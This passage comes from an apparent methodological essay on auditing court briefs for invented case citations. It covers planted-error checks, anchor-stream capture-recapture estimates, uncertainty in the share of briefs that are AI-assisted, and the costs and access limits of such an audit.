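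Planting errors narrows this range with far less work. If the auditor plants one invented case in each of 300 other briefs and the software catches 270, its sensitivity is between about 86% and 93%. Dividing 18 by these figures gives 19 to 21 flawed briefs, before allowing for sampling error. Chatbots should generate the planted cases, so that they resemble real errors. Rechecking some unflagged briefs is still worthwhile, because it could reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

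### From flawed briefs to AI-assisted briefs

An audit gives the share of all briefs that contain an invented case. To turn this into a surviving error rate, the auditor has to divide by the share that are AI-assisted. If 0.5% of briefs contain an invented case and 18% are AI-assisted, the rate is

0.5% / 18% ≈ 2.8%

This assumes that AI produced all the invented cases. If people produced a tenth of them, the rate falls only slightly, to 2.5%. An audit of briefs from 2019 could show how common invented cases were without AI, and the auditor could subtract that share.

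The 18% is much less certain. It comes from Shah and Levy's test of complaints, which cite few cases, and it counts only AI text that a detector could recognize. The surviving error rate would be 1.3% if 40% of briefs involved AI in some way, and 5% if only 10% did. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Finding ten flawed briefs in 2,000 is consistent with a true share of 0.3% to 0.9%, and Shah and Levy's interval for AI text runs from 13% to 24%. Combining the extremes of these two ranges gives surviving error rates from about 1% to 7%.

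An audit in Nebraska's federal court could avoid some of this guesswork, because every brief there must carry a certificate about AI use. The auditor could compare the error rate of briefs with declared AI use with the rate for the rest. If invented cases turned up regularly in briefs certified as free of AI, some of those certificates would almost certainly be false.

### Using the sample as one of two lists

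The overlap between two trackers gives a poor estimate of missing cases, because both tend to include the same well-known ones and neither can include an error that nobody noticed. Replacing one tracker with a random sample of briefs solves both problems. The sample is drawn at random, so a brief that already appears on the other tracker is no more likely to be included than any other.

Statisticians call this an anchor stream. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used one in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* to count breast cancer recurrences among patients in the Atlanta area. Reports of possible recurrences had been arriving since 2013, but some recurrences went unreported and some reports were wrong. The researchers drew 200 patients at random, and trained staff read their medical records to see whose cancer had returned.

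The estimate keeps the cases that the existing list already has and scales up only the ones it lacks:

total = cases on the list + (cases found only by the sample / share of the population sampled)

Suppose a court received 20,000 briefs last year and a tracker lists 40 of them for citing invented cases. An auditor draws 2,000 briefs at random, a tenth of the total, and finds 20 with invented cases. Four of the 20 are on the tracker, so it missed 16. The estimated total is 40 + 16 / 0.1 = 200, which means the tracker has recorded about a fifth of the flawed briefs.

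The sample alone also gives an estimate of 200 flawed briefs (20 / 0.1). Adding the tracker only narrows the margin of error, from about ±83 briefs to about ±74, and would barely narrow it if the tracker held just 5% of the flawed briefs. The ordinary two-list formula also gives 200 (40 × 20 / 4), but its margin of error is more than ±100 because it depends on an overlap of only four briefs.

If some entries on the list are wrong, Ge and colleagues multiply the number of entries by the share that are genuine, which they estimate from the listed patients who fall in the sample. If a tenth of the tracker's 40 entries were wrong, the total would become 36 + 160, or 196. A sample of court filings would include only a handful of the tracker's briefs, so it would be better to check all 40 by hand.

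The design works only if the auditors don't know which briefs are on the tracker, since they might otherwise look harder at those. They should also compare their results with a copy of the tracker from before the audit, because any findings they reported to Charlotin before the comparison would add to the list being tested.

### Cost, access and changed behavior

An audit for invented cases looks like a modest amount of work, about 14 weeks for one person. At a false alarm rate of 2.5%, the software would wrongly flag about 1,500 of 60,000 citations, and resolving those at ten minutes each would take 250 hours. Rechecking the 9,000 citations in 300 unflagged briefs at two minutes each would take another 300 hours. Reading 2,000 cases to see whether they support the arguments would take longer, perhaps 1,000 hours of a lawyer's time at half an hour per case.

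Auditing with software would also cost money, and the software would sometimes fail. The GPT-5 agent averaged about 15 steps per excerpt and ran out of its allowed 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, half of which contained two citations or fewer. An auditor would have to split long briefs into pieces and give the agent more steps. A database lookup is a far cheaper way to check whether a case exists. CourtListener offers developers a tool that compares all of a brief's citations with the more than 18 million in its database, according to Hicks, but it can't check whether the brief describes a case accurately.

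Paid databases are a more serious obstacle. Liu and colleagues cite commercial charges of up to $100 per query. At that price, clearing the 1,500 false flags would cost $150,000. A university or court with a flat subscription would pay much less, if its contract allowed this use. An auditor using only free sources could not resolve many of the citations. Counting all of these as invented would make the error rate far too high, while counting them as real would miss invented citations that imitate a commercial database's numbering.

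Sealed filings probably matter less. Suppose 3% of briefs were sealed, and 3% of those contained invented cases, compared with 1% of the rest. An audit that left out the sealed briefs would give a rate of 1% when the true figure was 1.06%. Leaving them out would mainly be a problem for someone studying a field such as trade secrets, where sealing is common.

Lawyers who expect random checks have more reason to look up their citations, so a permanent audit may make them more careful. Courts would welcome that, but researchers who wanted the error rate from before the audit would get a figure that was too low. They can avoid this problem by sampling briefs filed before the audit was announced, when lawyers didn't know to expect it.

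Sampling only closed cases would also make it easier to decide what to do with the errors. An auditor who finds an invented case in a pending lawsuit may be able to stop a judge from relying on it, and would find it hard to justify staying silent. But lawyers won't help with an audit, for example by saying in confidence whether they used AI, if it could lead to sanctions. Closed cases reduce that conflict, though some could still lead to discipline or a request to reopen the case. The disadvantage is that the findings would lag behind current AI use, since a case that closes in 2026 may contain briefs from 2024, when people were using much weaker models.
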